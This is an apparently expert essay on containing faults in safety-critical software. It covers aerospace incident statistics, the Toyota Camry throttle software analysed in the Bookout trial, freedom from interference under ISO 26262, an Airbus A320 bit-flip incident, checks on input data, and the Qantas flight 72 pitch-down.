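The ratio of wrong output to silent failures matters for isolation because a timer can detect a program that has stopped, but the kernel passes on a wrong altitude just as it would a correct one. Prokop judged that a reboot would seldom have helped either, clearing three of the eight silent failures and only one of the 47 cases of wrong output.

Missing code, a factor in 22 of the incidents, is hard to find by testing, because engineers who test only existing code against existing requirements have no reason to notice what is absent. Prokop recommends setting aside part of the testing for abnormal situations and random inputs. The gap is clearest in the eight incidents where the error came from a sensor. She judged that extra code could have prevented the outcome in seven of them, which fits Lutz's observation that missing operations were often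 checks on input data.

Prokop writes that in all 55 cases the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had told it to do, and she leaves the root causes to later research. Her figures therefore cannot show what share of accidents began with a wrong requirement, although the 40 per cent for missing code could be mistaken for that share.

The percentages also differ between versions of her work and within each paper. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, used 47 incidents and gave the share with missing code as 30 per cent in the abstract and 36 per cent in the results. The later paper gives programming errors as 16 per cent in the abstract and 18 per cent in the text, and the ten incidents in its table match the 18 per cent figure. With samples this small, reclassifying one incident changes a share by about two percentage points.

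### The origin of a fault and the route it takes

Even if the sampling were sound, these counts would be limited evidence about containment because they classify faults by origin. Whether a partition contains a fault depends on how the fault's effects reach the rest of the system. The effects of both coding faults and requirements faults can spread by routes that a partition blocks or by routes that it leaves open.

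| Origin | Effect spreads through shared memory or processor time | Effect leaves through the component's own output |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A stray write heads for a neighbour's data, and the partition blocks it | A rounding error makes a result drift, and the partition lets the result through |
| Requirements | A program has to process more data than fits in its time slot, and the partition cuts it off | Software has to shut down an engine on a signal that may be false, and the partition lets the command through |

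The studies mostly count faults by the rows of this table, but a containment claim depends on the columns. For example, every fault in a component could be a coding fault, and isolation might still contain none of them if they all produced wrong numbers that other components used.

The incidents Prokop lists include several coding faults of this kind. A rounding error that grew over time made a Patriot battery miss an incoming missile, and a missing decimal point in a data file sent a Titan rocket out of control. Neither fault involved one program interfering with another, so memory protection would not have helped.

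Her one-line descriptions allow a rough count of the first column. Three clearly describe work that stalled or stopped because a shared resource ran short: less urgent tasks holding up urgent ones on Mars Pathfinder, full memory repeatedly resetting the Spirit rover, and an Amazon cloud service reaching its limit on simultaneous tasks. Fuller accounts might add a few more. By comparison, 23 of the 55 errors entered as stored data, sensor readings or commands, which a partition has to let in for the component to do its job.

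The argument against relying on isolation alone is stronger when it is based on routes than on requirements, but it still covers only incidents that people recorded.

### Faults that testing had already removed

Coding faults may be rare in these samples because developers are good at finding them. According to *Persistent Software Errors*, an older paper on faults that survive into operation, people find simple errors quickly and correct them cheaply, while errors that elude normal review last much longer. Tests usually compare a program with its requirements, so they can expose a coding fault, but a program that correctly implements a wrong requirement will pass.

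Studies of ordinary software development fit this explanation. Lutz and Mikulski cite a study by Leszak and colleagues of defects found before release, in which implementation faults accounted for 75 per cent of the effort. They also cite Lauesen and Vinter, who examined 200 defect reports from the first few months after a product's release and found that missing requirements were the most common cause. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because they covered different products and Leszak's team measured effort instead of counting faults.

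A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let developers introduce $c$ coding faults and $r$ requirements faults, and let them remove fractions $d_c$ and $d_r$ of each before the software enters service. Requirements faults then make up this share of what remains:

$$\frac{r(1-d_r)}{r(1-d_r)+c(1-d_c)}$$

If software starts with 75 coding faults and 25 requirements faults, and testing removes 98 per cent of the coding faults and 60 per cent of the requirements faults, an average of 1.5 coding faults and 10 requirements faults remain. Requirements faults then make up 87 per cent of the remaining faults, up from a quarter at the start. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

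If lighter testing removed only 80 per cent of the component's coding faults, fifteen would remain, and the share of faults due to requirements would fall to 40 per cent.

The second case is the one that matters for partitioning, because a less assured component gets less testing than spacecraft flight software or an assured core, which both get a lot. A reviewer who applied the spaceflight percentages to such a component would probably underestimate its coding faults, and therefore the partition's benefit.

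### Incidents that nobody recorded

If a partition blocks a stray write and the system carries on, there may be no accident or investigation, and so no entry in a list of historic failures. Prokop's categories also do not include whether a system had partitions, so her data cannot show how many incidents isolation prevented.

Public lists are incomplete in other ways. In an earlier stage of the work, NASA (2022) described 42 incidents but presented results only for the 24 that were not proprietary. Prokop's list also lacks the Magellan spacecraft, which Rushby reports was caught in a loop by a flaw in its kernel. Prokop found no incidents that came from an operating system, but this is less reassuring about the kernels that enforce partitions because at least one relevant close call is missing.

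Other collections are not meant to be representative. Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, surveyed a dozen published reports of aircraft accidents and incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. In the typical pattern they describe, one component produces an error and the components downstream react to it as their designers intended. Standards for verifying software do not catch this, because each downstream component meets its requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues selected cases that had these characteristics, so their survey shows how such accidents happen but does not show how common they are.

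### Labels assigned in hindsight

The computers on F-22 fighters crashed when the planes crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that engineers write requirements detailed enough to cover such a crossing, although these requirements are easy to write after an accident. She asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error.

In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski similarly reject the idea that a good process can reveal every requirement early in development. They write that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated systems after the systems are in use. A requirement discovered in the fifth year of a mission was missing until then, but calling its absence an error suggests that the original engineers could have foreseen it. Prokop thought that they could not reasonably have done so in nine of her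 55 cases.

Prokop's classifications depend heavily on judgement. She describes the command that caused the loss of Phobos 1 as "unchecked" and the number overflow that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket as "unprotected", yet she says that extra code could not have prevented either incident. A stricter reader would say it could have, which would raise the share of incidents attributed to missing code. Prokop also classifies Phobos 1 as a case of a bad command, but in Rushby's account a keyboard buffer overflowed, which would make it a coding fault that a partition could have stopped.

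Sometimes the information needed to classify a fault does not exist. Leveson studied spacecraft accidents and found several official reports in which investigators blamed the software without examining how it had been developed. Without that information, an analyst has little basis for deciding whether the fault was a wrong requirement, a misread requirement or a coding error. NASA's *Software Non-conformance Levels and Fields* sets out standard grades and fields for recording defects, which should make future counts easier to compare, but it cannot make up for facts that investigators never gathered.

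### Where to look first

None of the percentages can be used as the probability that a partition will contain a hazard. Prokop classed 18 per cent of her incidents as programming errors, for instance, but this does not show that isolation addresses only 18 per cent of the risk. Some of those errors would have passed through a partition, and partitions may have stopped other errors from causing incidents she would have counted.

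Heavy testing, selective records and generous labels can change the proportions, but well-tested systems still had serious faults involving bad inputs, missing checks and situations nobody had planned for. Lutz found such faults before launch, Lutz and Mikulski found them in flight, and Prokop found them in accidents. Most of this evidence comes from NASA and its contractors, so the agreement may partly reflect one engineering culture. Even so, real systems have repeatedly failed in this way, and a containment claim that covers only protected memory and guaranteed processor time does not address it.

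A reviewer should still check the partition, particularly when the software behind it has had little testing. Judging by the counts, much of the remaining time should probably go to what crosses the boundary: how the assured core handles a plausible but wrong reading, who checks the limits and settings it loads, and how it behaves while recovering from another fault. Prokop expects errors in stored settings to become more important as developers configure software for each flight instead of rewriting it. She calls this speculation, but nine of her 55 incidents already began with such errors.

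## Checking that the isolation holds: Toyota's throttle software

To check a partition, a reviewer lists every resource that two components share, such as memory, processor time, input circuits and the operating system's records. For each one, the reviewer then names the mechanism that stops one component from harming the other through it. A resource with no such mechanism is a gap in the containment claim.

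A monitor watches another component and puts the system into a safe state if that component goes wrong. It offers no protection against a fault that disables both of them, so a system with a monitor needs an extra check for whether any single fault could do that.

The throttle software in Toyota's 2005 Camry is a good example because a lawsuit made much of its design public. It also shows how hard it is to establish whether a gap in a design caused a particular crash.

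### One processor and its 24 tasks

The throttle is the valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power it produces. The 2005 Camry used a motor, rather than a cable from the accelerator pedal, to open the throttle. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and software on the engine computer's main processor calculated how far the motor should open the throttle. A second processor, the monitor chip, checked the main processor.

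Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code with a team of engineers. He then testified for the plaintiffs in Bookout v. Toyota, a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a fatal crash. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, describes 24 tasks on the main processor, all of which should always be running.

The most important task was called "Task X" at the trial because its real name was secret. Every 8 milliseconds, it calculated the throttle command from the pedal position and wrote it to a global variable, a place in memory that any part of the program can read or change. A separate motor control task read the command and drove the throttle motor. Task X also ran the cruise control and all five of the main processor's fail-safe modes, which limit or cut engine power when something goes wrong. The throttle calculation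 therefore shared a task with the software meant to catch its errors.

The tasks also had no separate memory. NASA engineers examined the software for the US road-safety agency before the trial and found one large memory space that every task could use without restriction, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*.

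Toyota relied on mirroring instead of partitions. The program stores a second copy of a variable elsewhere, so that a mismatch reveals corruption. According to Barr, Toyota mirrored many variables but not the throttle command or the records that told the operating system which tasks to run. The main processor's memory also lacked hardware error detection and correction, which stores extra bits so that the chip can find and repair a flipped one.

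### From one corrupted bit to a stuck throttle

Barr's scenario runs as follows:

1. A software defect or a stray particle flips a bit in the operating system's records, and the system stops running Task X. The other tasks carry on.
2. The accelerator pedal and the cruise control switches no longer affect the throttle.
3. The motor control task keeps reading the last command and holds the throttle at that angle. If the same corruption also changed the command, the throttle moves to a new angle, because a corrupted command looks exactly like a driver pressing the pedal.
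4. The fail-safes inside Task X do nothing, because they stopped with it. Most of the fault codes that a mechanic would look for afterwards also depended on Task X.

The car still had a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the processor unless the software regularly resets it. In a system with many tasks, the software should reset the timer only after confirming that every task is alive. The Camry's software reset the timer in a routine triggered by the processor's clock, and that routine kept working after Task X had died. Barr found that the watchdog could detect the death of only one task, which ran every millisecond.

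Toyota designed the watchdog to detect an overloaded processor. Philip Koopman points out in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that a dead task reduces the load, so an overload detector is even less likely to react. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the plaintiffs.

The monitor chip had several checks, but most were useless without Task X because they had no independent information about what the driver wanted. The exception was the "brake echo check", which compared the brake pedal's state with what the main processor reported. If Task X was dead when the driver pressed or released the brake, the chip could detect the mismatch, cut the throttle and then stall the engine. But if the driver was already braking when the task died, the check did nothing until the driver took their foot completely off the brake,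 which few drivers in a speeding car would think to do.

Tests in real cars supported this part of the scenario. In one, with a set speed of 68 miles per hour, the throttle stuck open when the task died, and the car accelerated past 90. The unintended acceleration lasted 30 seconds, and no fail-safe stopped it. In another, at about 45 miles per hour, the driver had a foot lightly on the brake when the task died, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds.

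Barr also used vehicle tests and the source code to list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. Fifteen deaths went undetected in at least one test. The car detected four others only if the driver moved a pedal, four more stalled the engine through other mechanisms, and the watchdog detected one. Since any set of tasks might die together, there are $2^{24}$ combinations (more than 16 million), far too many to test.

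These tests start with a dead task, so they are good evidence of what happens in a real car after a task dies, but not of how often tasks die in ordinary driving.

### What might corrupt the memory

One possible source is the stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary data for the functions it is running. If the stack outgrows its space, it overwrites whatever lies next to it, which in the Camry was the operating system's data. A stack overflow could therefore have killed Task X.

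Toyota had told NASA that the stack would fill at most 41 per cent of its 4,096 bytes. Barr calculated 94 per cent, which leaves about 250 bytes spare instead of about 2,400. He found that Toyota's estimate had missed some function calls, ignored about 350 library and assembly functions, and left out the memory the operating system needs to switch between tasks. His own figure excluded the software's use of recursion, in which a function calls itself and may use much more memory each time. Nothing checked the stack while the car was running, although the cheaper 2005 Corolla had such a check.

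Barr's analysis shows that the safety margin was far smaller than Toyota believed. But at 94 per cent the stack still fits in its allotted memory, and his slides do not record an overflow in any car.

Hardware can corrupt memory too. Koopman estimated how often this might matter for one model year of Camrys, assuming 430,000 cars, an hour of driving a day, and 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours for each chip:

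$$430{,}000 \times 365 \times \frac{0.2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 31 \text{ faults a year}$$

That is about one every 12 days. The fault rate comes from general research on chips, and Koopman calls the numbers approximate. Not every "dangerous" fault would make a car run away, because the fail-safes catch some faults and only a few places in memory can kill Task X or move the throttle. The estimate is still a good argument against relying on road tests. Toyota drove about 35 million miles in system tests, while the cars from one model year would spend about 157 million hours on the road every year.

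### Two chips that could fail together

Koopman analysed the design in terms of fault containment regions, which are parts of a system, usually hardware, with barriers that faults cannot cross in either direction. He explains in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) that a fault can have any effect inside its own region, so a region cannot reliably check itself.

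Koopman testified that the main processor and the monitor chip formed a single fault containment region because the design did not isolate them well. The pedal had two sensors, but both signals passed through one converter that turned voltages into numbers. According to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*, the converter was on the monitor chip and supplied both processors. If it misread the pedal, the processors could agree on a wrong value.

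In Koopman's alternative, each chip has its own inputs and the two compare readings. If one chip reads the pedal at 16 degrees and the other reads 30, both shut down or restart. He told the court that sharing anything makes a system unsafe. This is probably too strict for a working rule, because components in the same car always share something. A reviewer can reasonably accept a shared item if its failure would lead to a safe state or if something outside it would detect the failure.

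Applied to the Camry, the check gives this list:

| Shared item | Protection | Gap that Barr or Koopman reported |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor's memory | Second copies of many variables | No copy of the throttle command or the operating system's task records; no error correction |
| Stack | An estimate of its greatest size | The estimate was too low, and nothing checked the stack during driving |
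| Processor time | Watchdog | It detected the death of only one task |
| Task X, which both controlled the throttle and ran the fail-safes | Brake check on the monitor chip | It needed the driver to press or release the brake |
| Converter for the pedal signals | Two pedal sensors | Both signals went through the same converter |

Barr thought a few more instructions on the monitor chip would have greatly improved the design. They would have made the chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the necessary signals, memory and processing time, and a restart at speed would cause only a brief drop in engine revolutions.

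### What the 2011 investigations found

In 2010, after investigating thousands of complaints of unintended acceleration, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to look for electronic causes. NASA identified two faults that could, in theory, open the throttle wide without detection: a software failure on the main processor, and a pair of pedal sensor faults that imitated a valid signal.

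NASA's engineers searched the software and found no place where corrupting a single variable would cause unintended acceleration. They cautioned that no practical amount of testing could prove the software free of faults, and that its shared memory made automated analysis harder. Barr claims that his team did find such a place.

NASA used warranty records to test the theory that pairs of undetected sensor faults were causing runaway cars. If they were, single faults should have been much more common, and the car would have detected those and warned owners, who would have taken it in for repair. But there were fewer such repairs than complaints of high-power acceleration, so NASA judged the theory implausible. This reasoning works well for damaged sensors but poorly for corrupted memory, because restarting the car clears the memory and a mechanic would then find nothing to repair.

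NHTSA's strongest evidence came from investigating 58 crashes of Camrys with electronic throttles in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It chose cars likely to have event recorder data. Investigators excluded six crashes because the recorder data were missing or wrong, and twelve because the circumstances did not resemble unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, they attributed one to a floor mat that had trapped the pedal and 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking, and in another six the driver braked only at the last moment.

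The brakes also worked independently of the throttle. In NHTSA's tests, they could stop a Camry that began accelerating at low speed, even with the throttle wide open. So when a driver reports that a parked car leapt forward just as the brakes failed, the most likely explanation is that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. This argument is weaker at highway speed, because pressing the brake pedal repeatedly can use up the vacuum that assists the brakes. Koopman cites NHTSA measurements in which holding a car against a wide-open throttle took an average of about 175 pounds of force on the pedal without the vacuum, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with it.

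The National Academies concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation. The reviewers judged the decision by NHTSA's purpose, which is to find defects that present a demonstrable hazard, and not by whether the agency had explored every way the electronics could fail. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, as saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. His claim was much stronger than NASA's, which was only that it did not find the electronics to be a likely cause.

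Barr argues that NASA worked from wrong information. By his account, it believed that the 2005 Camry's main memory had error correction, that Toyota had mirrored every critical variable and that the stack was less than half full. NASA also did not receive the monitor chip's source code, which Toyota did not have either because a supplier had written it.

If Barr is right about this, NASA's failure to find a software cause is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2011. The crash recorder findings do not depend on those mistakes. They suggest that pedal errors explain most complaints of this kind, although they cannot rule out a rare software fault in another crash.

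### What caused the Bookout crash

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Camry would not slow down, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), whose account is highly critical of Toyota. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks of 150 feet and 25 feet. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

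Toyota's lawyers suggested that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and then braked too late. Barr thought an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. He cited a witness account of an alert driver using the brakes, the absence of a mechanical fault or a trapped pedal, and another expert's view that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. He admitted he could not identify the specific defect with certainty.

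His theory requires an awkward sequence of events. If Task X had died before Bookout touched the brake, pressing the pedal should have triggered the brake echo check, which would have cut the throttle to idle in about 200 milliseconds and stalled the engine about three seconds later. So the task must have died while her foot was on the brake. But a driver who is braking has usually released the accelerator, so the last throttle command should have been low. The corruption therefore probably had to open the throttle as well as kill the task. Bookout then had to press the brake often enough to use up the vacuum without ever fully releasing the pedal.

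Barr answered parts of this objection by arguing that one corruption could both kill the task and change the command, and that many people who pump the brakes do not lift their foot completely. Each step is possible, but the car kept no record that any of them happened. Finding many defects in the software does not show that they did, because almost all large programs have defects, and most defects do not cause the accident under investigation.

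The skid marks are also inconclusive. They show hard braking, but a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal could have left them by pulling the parking brake. Inferring an open throttle from the marks requires calculating how far the car should have travelled.

Toyota's software expert testified that no "realistic" fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would have caught any realistic failure. The first point is a fair challenge to Barr's account of the crash, but the second is a poor defence of the design because the vehicle tests produced dangerous behaviour that no fail-safe caught. Engineers separate a monitor from the function it watches because they cannot predict every fault. The evidence for the design weaknesses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one of them caused the crash that killed Schwarz.

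### The verdict and the settlements

The jury decided for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's estate. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed amount before they could.

The jury's verdict established who was liable but did not resolve the engineering dispute, because a civil jury decides what is more likely than not and has little means of checking experts' claims. Koopman reported in September 2014 that no other case about the safety of Toyota's throttle software had gone to trial. The remaining federal trials were on hold while Toyota settled hundreds of claims, and the company still denied that the throttle system was flawed.

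Toyota also made two larger payments, but neither is evidence of faulty software. In 2012 it agreed to pay $1.6 billion to settle owners' claims for economic loss, while denying those claims. In 2014 it accepted a $1.2 billion penalty in a US criminal case for concealing problems with floor mats and sticking pedals.

### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, was first published in 2011, after the 2005 Camry was built. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. If components with different grades share a computer, developers must either build them all to the highest of those grades or show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in one component can cause another to violate a safety requirement. Freedom from interference is the automotive counterpart of partitioning in aircraft.

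The standard's guidance covers interference with another component's timing and memory, as partitioning does. It also covers faults in the data that components exchange, which may arrive late, damaged, out of order or not at all.

A modern developer could remove several of the Camry's gaps with hardware memory protection. If the hardware let only Task X write to the throttle command, a stray write from another task would fail. Similar protection for the operating system's records would prevent an ordinary task from corrupting them and so killing Task X.

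This would not have separated Task X's throttle calculation from its fail-safes, because freedom from interference applies between components and the two were parts of the same one. Even in a perfect partition, both would have failed at once if Task X stopped running. Developers would have had to move the fail-safes somewhere that would keep working without Task X and give them their own way to determine what the driver was doing.

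Freedom from interference also covers only failures that spread from one component to another. A power fault can stop a function and its monitor together without either interfering with the other. ISO 26262 has a stricter requirement, independence, that covers such common causes as well.

### The Airbus A320 action

Memory can also go wrong without any interference between programs. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising from Mexico to New Jersey pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recorded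 an altitude loss of about 100 feet and minor injuries to 22 people.

The BEA notice adds that the event probably occurred during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (28 November 2025) warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the earlier version L103+ before the next flight. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an explanation from a space weather centre, reports that about 6,000 aircraft were affected and lists a bit flipped by a high-energy particle as the most likely trigger.

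The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the change compulsory the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced that order in July 2026, keeping its main requirement but allowing other unaffected versions. The new directive calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Daniels, who discusses the software's susceptibility to such bit flips, notes that the NTSB's investigation was still open when he wrote. The directive shows that regulators considered the L104 computers unsafe, but the claim that a particle caused the malfunction is still Airbus's explanation, not an official finding.

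If Airbus is right, no program overwrote another program's data. A memory management unit can block a stray write, but it can't stop a particle from changing a stored bit, because no write takes place. Protection against this has to come from error-correcting memory, duplicate copies, checks on the values or another computer. In Barr's scenario for the Camry, either a software defect or a particle could start the corruption, so a reviewer has to check each protection against both causes.

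Airbus also reported that earlier software on the same hardware was not affected. This suggests that resistance to the bit flips depended at least partly on the software, and that an update had weakened it. A reviewer who had checked the ELAC's protections under the old version would have needed to check them again after the update, even though the hardware had not changed.

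## Checking the live data that an assured core acts on

An assured core in a perfect partition can still do harm by acting on a wrong number that another component sent. To look for this danger, a reviewer lists the core's inputs and records four things about each:

1. Which component produces it.
2. That producer's development assurance level.
3. What the core's designers assume about the input.
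4. What the core does if the assumption is false.

An imaginary Level A autopilot might have these inputs, among others:

| Input | Producer and level | Assumption | Effect if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Air data computer, Level A | Close to the true speed and less than a tenth of a second old | The autopilot raises the nose of an aircraft that is already slow, and the wing stalls |
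| Target altitude | Flight management system, Level C | Above any terrain ahead | The autopilot descends towards a ridge |
| Request for a self-test | Maintenance program, Level E | Arrives only on the ground | The autopilot moves the control surfaces in flight |

The reviewer then looks for rows in which a less assured producer can have a serious effect. The flight management system here is Level C, but an error in its target altitude could cause the aircraft to fly into a mountain. Unless the autopilot or something else checks that altitude, the system can contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, so Level C is too low.

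Data from a Level A producer also need checking, because careful development does not stop a probe from icing over or a chip from failing. The reviewer should also trace each value back to its origin, because a Level A program that converts a Level D program's figure into other units will pass on any error in it. Settings that the core loads from files are inputs too, but they need different checks.

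### Checks on incoming values

A core can run four common checks on the values it receives:

| Check | What it rejects | Error that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A value outside fixed limits | A wrong value inside the limits |
| Rate | A value that has changed faster than the real quantity could | A slow drift |
| Freshness | A message whose time stamp or counter is too old | A stuck reading that the sender keeps putting into new messages |
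| Cross-comparison | A value that disagrees with other sources | An error that the sources share |

Tighter limits catch more errors, but they also reject more true values. An aircraft in a violent gust may produce readings that look impossible, and its flight controls need those readings more than usual.

Cross-comparison is more useful with three sources than with two. If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. With three, the core can use the median, or middle value. If the readings are 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6, the median is 2.3, whereas the average is 18.3. A single wrong reading, however large its error, cannot pull the median outside the range of the two good readings.

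Checking live data against redundant sources works only if the sources fail independently, so they need to be in separate fault containment regions. Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, writes that choosing between redundant values involves "a host of delicate issues, understood by very few", so engineers end up with homespun designs. He treats data sent at the wrong time as a separate problem, which a fixed, enforced schedule can eliminate.

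The core also needs a rule for what to do after it rejects a value. It might switch to another source, return control to the pilot or keep using the last good value. An old value is safe only briefly because the aircraft keeps moving, so the core must eventually go back to live data, and the software rule for doing so can also be wrong.

### Data and control coupling

DO-178C requires developers to examine two kinds of dependence between components. Data coupling is a component's dependence on data it does not exclusively control. Control coupling is one component's influence on another's execution, for example by calling it, interrupting it or making it wait.

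To analyse data coupling, engineers list every data item passed between components, which component writes it, which components read it and in what order. For control coupling, they list every call, interrupt and message that can start, stop or delay another component. At Levels A to C, they must then confirm that the tests derived from the requirements exercised these connections.

The analysis can reveal an untested connection, or a program that reads a value before another program has written it. But a test can exercise a connection without sending a dangerous value through it. If every test sends a plausible airspeed, the tests cover the connection but don't show how the core handles an implausible one.

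*Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes how a certified helicopter system restricted both kinds of coupling under the earlier DO-178B. The system managed the equipment and data for the flight displays, and ran Level A, Level B and Level E software on one processor. Software could read shared data of any level but write only to shared data of its own level, and the memory management unit could enforce the limit on writing. Memory protection could not make Level E data safe for Level A software to use, so the developers had to verify that invalid data would not lead to an uncontrolled failure.

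Only Level A software could start software of another level, and it had to do so through the kernel. Without this rule, a Level A program might have called a Level B program that then called a Level E program, even though the requirements forbade Level E software from running in flight. The rule does not ensure that the called program finishes, so if the Level A program waits for an answer, a less assured program stuck in a loop can delay it until a timer interrupts.

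The partitioning used about 1 per cent of the processor's capacity and took about 1 per cent of the development effort. The effort figure covers building the partitions and probably leaves out most of the work of verifying what Level A software did with the data it read.

Rushby points out that control can also flow against the direction of the data. If a sender puts messages in a queue and has to wait when the queue is full, a receiver that stops reading will eventually stop the sender, even though it never sends any data back. A sender that overwrites its previous value never has to wait, so errors can travel only towards the receiver. Overwriting suits airspeed, where only the latest value matters, but not a report of a single event, because the sender needs confirmation that the receiver got it.

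### Reasoning from assumptions

Coupling analysis identifies the connections, but engineers still have to show that the core behaves safely when it uses them. The method that Rushby prefers, assume/guarantee reasoning, works as follows. Engineers prove that component $A$ delivers a property $p$ if its environment delivers $q$, which they can write as $\langle q\rangle A\langle p\rangle$. They separately prove that component $B$ delivers $q$ if its environment delivers $p$. When the two run together, each is the other's environment, and under certain technical conditions the combination delivers both properties:

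$$\langle q\rangle A\langle p\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle p\rangle B\langle q\rangle \quad\text{give}\quad A\parallel B \text{ delivers } p \text{ and } q.$$

The argument looks circular because each component's guarantee depends on the other's. One way to avoid the circularity is to reason forward in time. If both guarantees hold at the start, and each component's next output depends only on what the other has already done, then neither guarantee can be the first to fail.

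For a reviewer, $q$ is the assumption recorded in the list of inputs. Finding the right one is difficult. Rushby notes that when developers build general-purpose components without knowing about each other, the assumptions and guarantees fit only through luck or unusual foresight. He suggests designing $A$ first and then working out the weakest assumption under which it delivers $p$, so that engineers know exactly what any neighbouring component must provide.

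### What a self-checking pair assumes

Rushby uses a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults, to demonstrate the search for assumptions. A distributor sends an input $x$ to two identical processors. Each computes $f(x)$, and a checker compares the results. If they match, the checker passes one of them on; otherwise, it raises a fault flag and the pair shuts down.

The pair should never deliver a wrong result without raising the flag. To test this, Rushby modelled the design and added an imaginary perfect processor that always supplied the right answer. He then used a model checker, a program that searches for sequences of events that break a stated claim. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that ruled it out and searched again. In the end he had four ways for the pair to deliver a wrong result:

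- Both processors are faulty and produce the same wrong result.
- Both processors work, but the distributor sends them two different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result.
- The distributor sends the right input to a faulty processor and a wrong input to a working one, and their results happen to match.
- The distributor sends the same wrong input to both processors.

The model checker verified the design once he had ruled out all four, although he had assumed for simplicity that the checker itself was perfect.

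Two processors can receive different wrong inputs and still produce the same wrong result, a case that is easy to overlook. Suppose they round numbers to the nearest ten. The true input is 12, but one processor receives 17 and the other 19. Both return 20 instead of 10, so the checker finds a match. Engineers often simplify a model of such a system by replacing $f(x)$ with something like $x+1$. That would have hidden the problem, because different inputs would always have given different results. The checker can catch the error if each processor sends its input along with its result.

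Rushby considers the cases with a faulty processor improbable because they need two faults at once. The remaining case, in which both processors receive the same wrong input, needs only one. Comparing their results cannot reveal the fault, since both compute the same result from the same input, and separating the processors more thoroughly would not help. Rushby leaves this case to the people who use such pairs, who have to justify the input by some means outside the pair.

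### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a fault in one data unit and a gap in the flight control software that used its data.

The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supplied other systems with values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers lower the nose when they receive a high value.

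Two minutes before the pitch-down, unit 1 began sending brief false values, called spikes. Its processor was probably combining the value of one quantity with the label of another. Investigators never established what triggered the fault. They thought a software bug or electromagnetic interference unlikely, and lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. The unit marked nearly all its inertial data as invalid but sent the false air data, including the angle of attack, as valid.

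The flight control computers did not trust a single unit. They filtered the angle of attack with these rules:

- Every 40 milliseconds, compare the three values with their median. If one stays too far from the median for more than 1 second, ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- For controlling the aircraft, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast it can change.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 strays too far from the median, hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
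- When the 1.2 seconds end, take the current average of units 1 and 2 for one sample, without limiting its rate of change or checking it against the median. Then return to normal.

For most other quantities the computers used the median. Airbus avoided the median here because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, while the sensor for unit 1 was on the left. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both sensors on the right could be wrong, which would make the median wrong even though the left sensor was correct.

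Airbus used simulations to find a pattern of spikes that reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down. The first pitch-down fits this sequence:

| Time since the first spike began | Angle of attack from unit 1 | Angle of attack that the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | Normal, about 2.3° | 2.3°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
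| 0 seconds | First spike | 2.3°, held from before the spike |
| Within 1 second | Back to normal | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Back to normal | Falls gradually from 26° |

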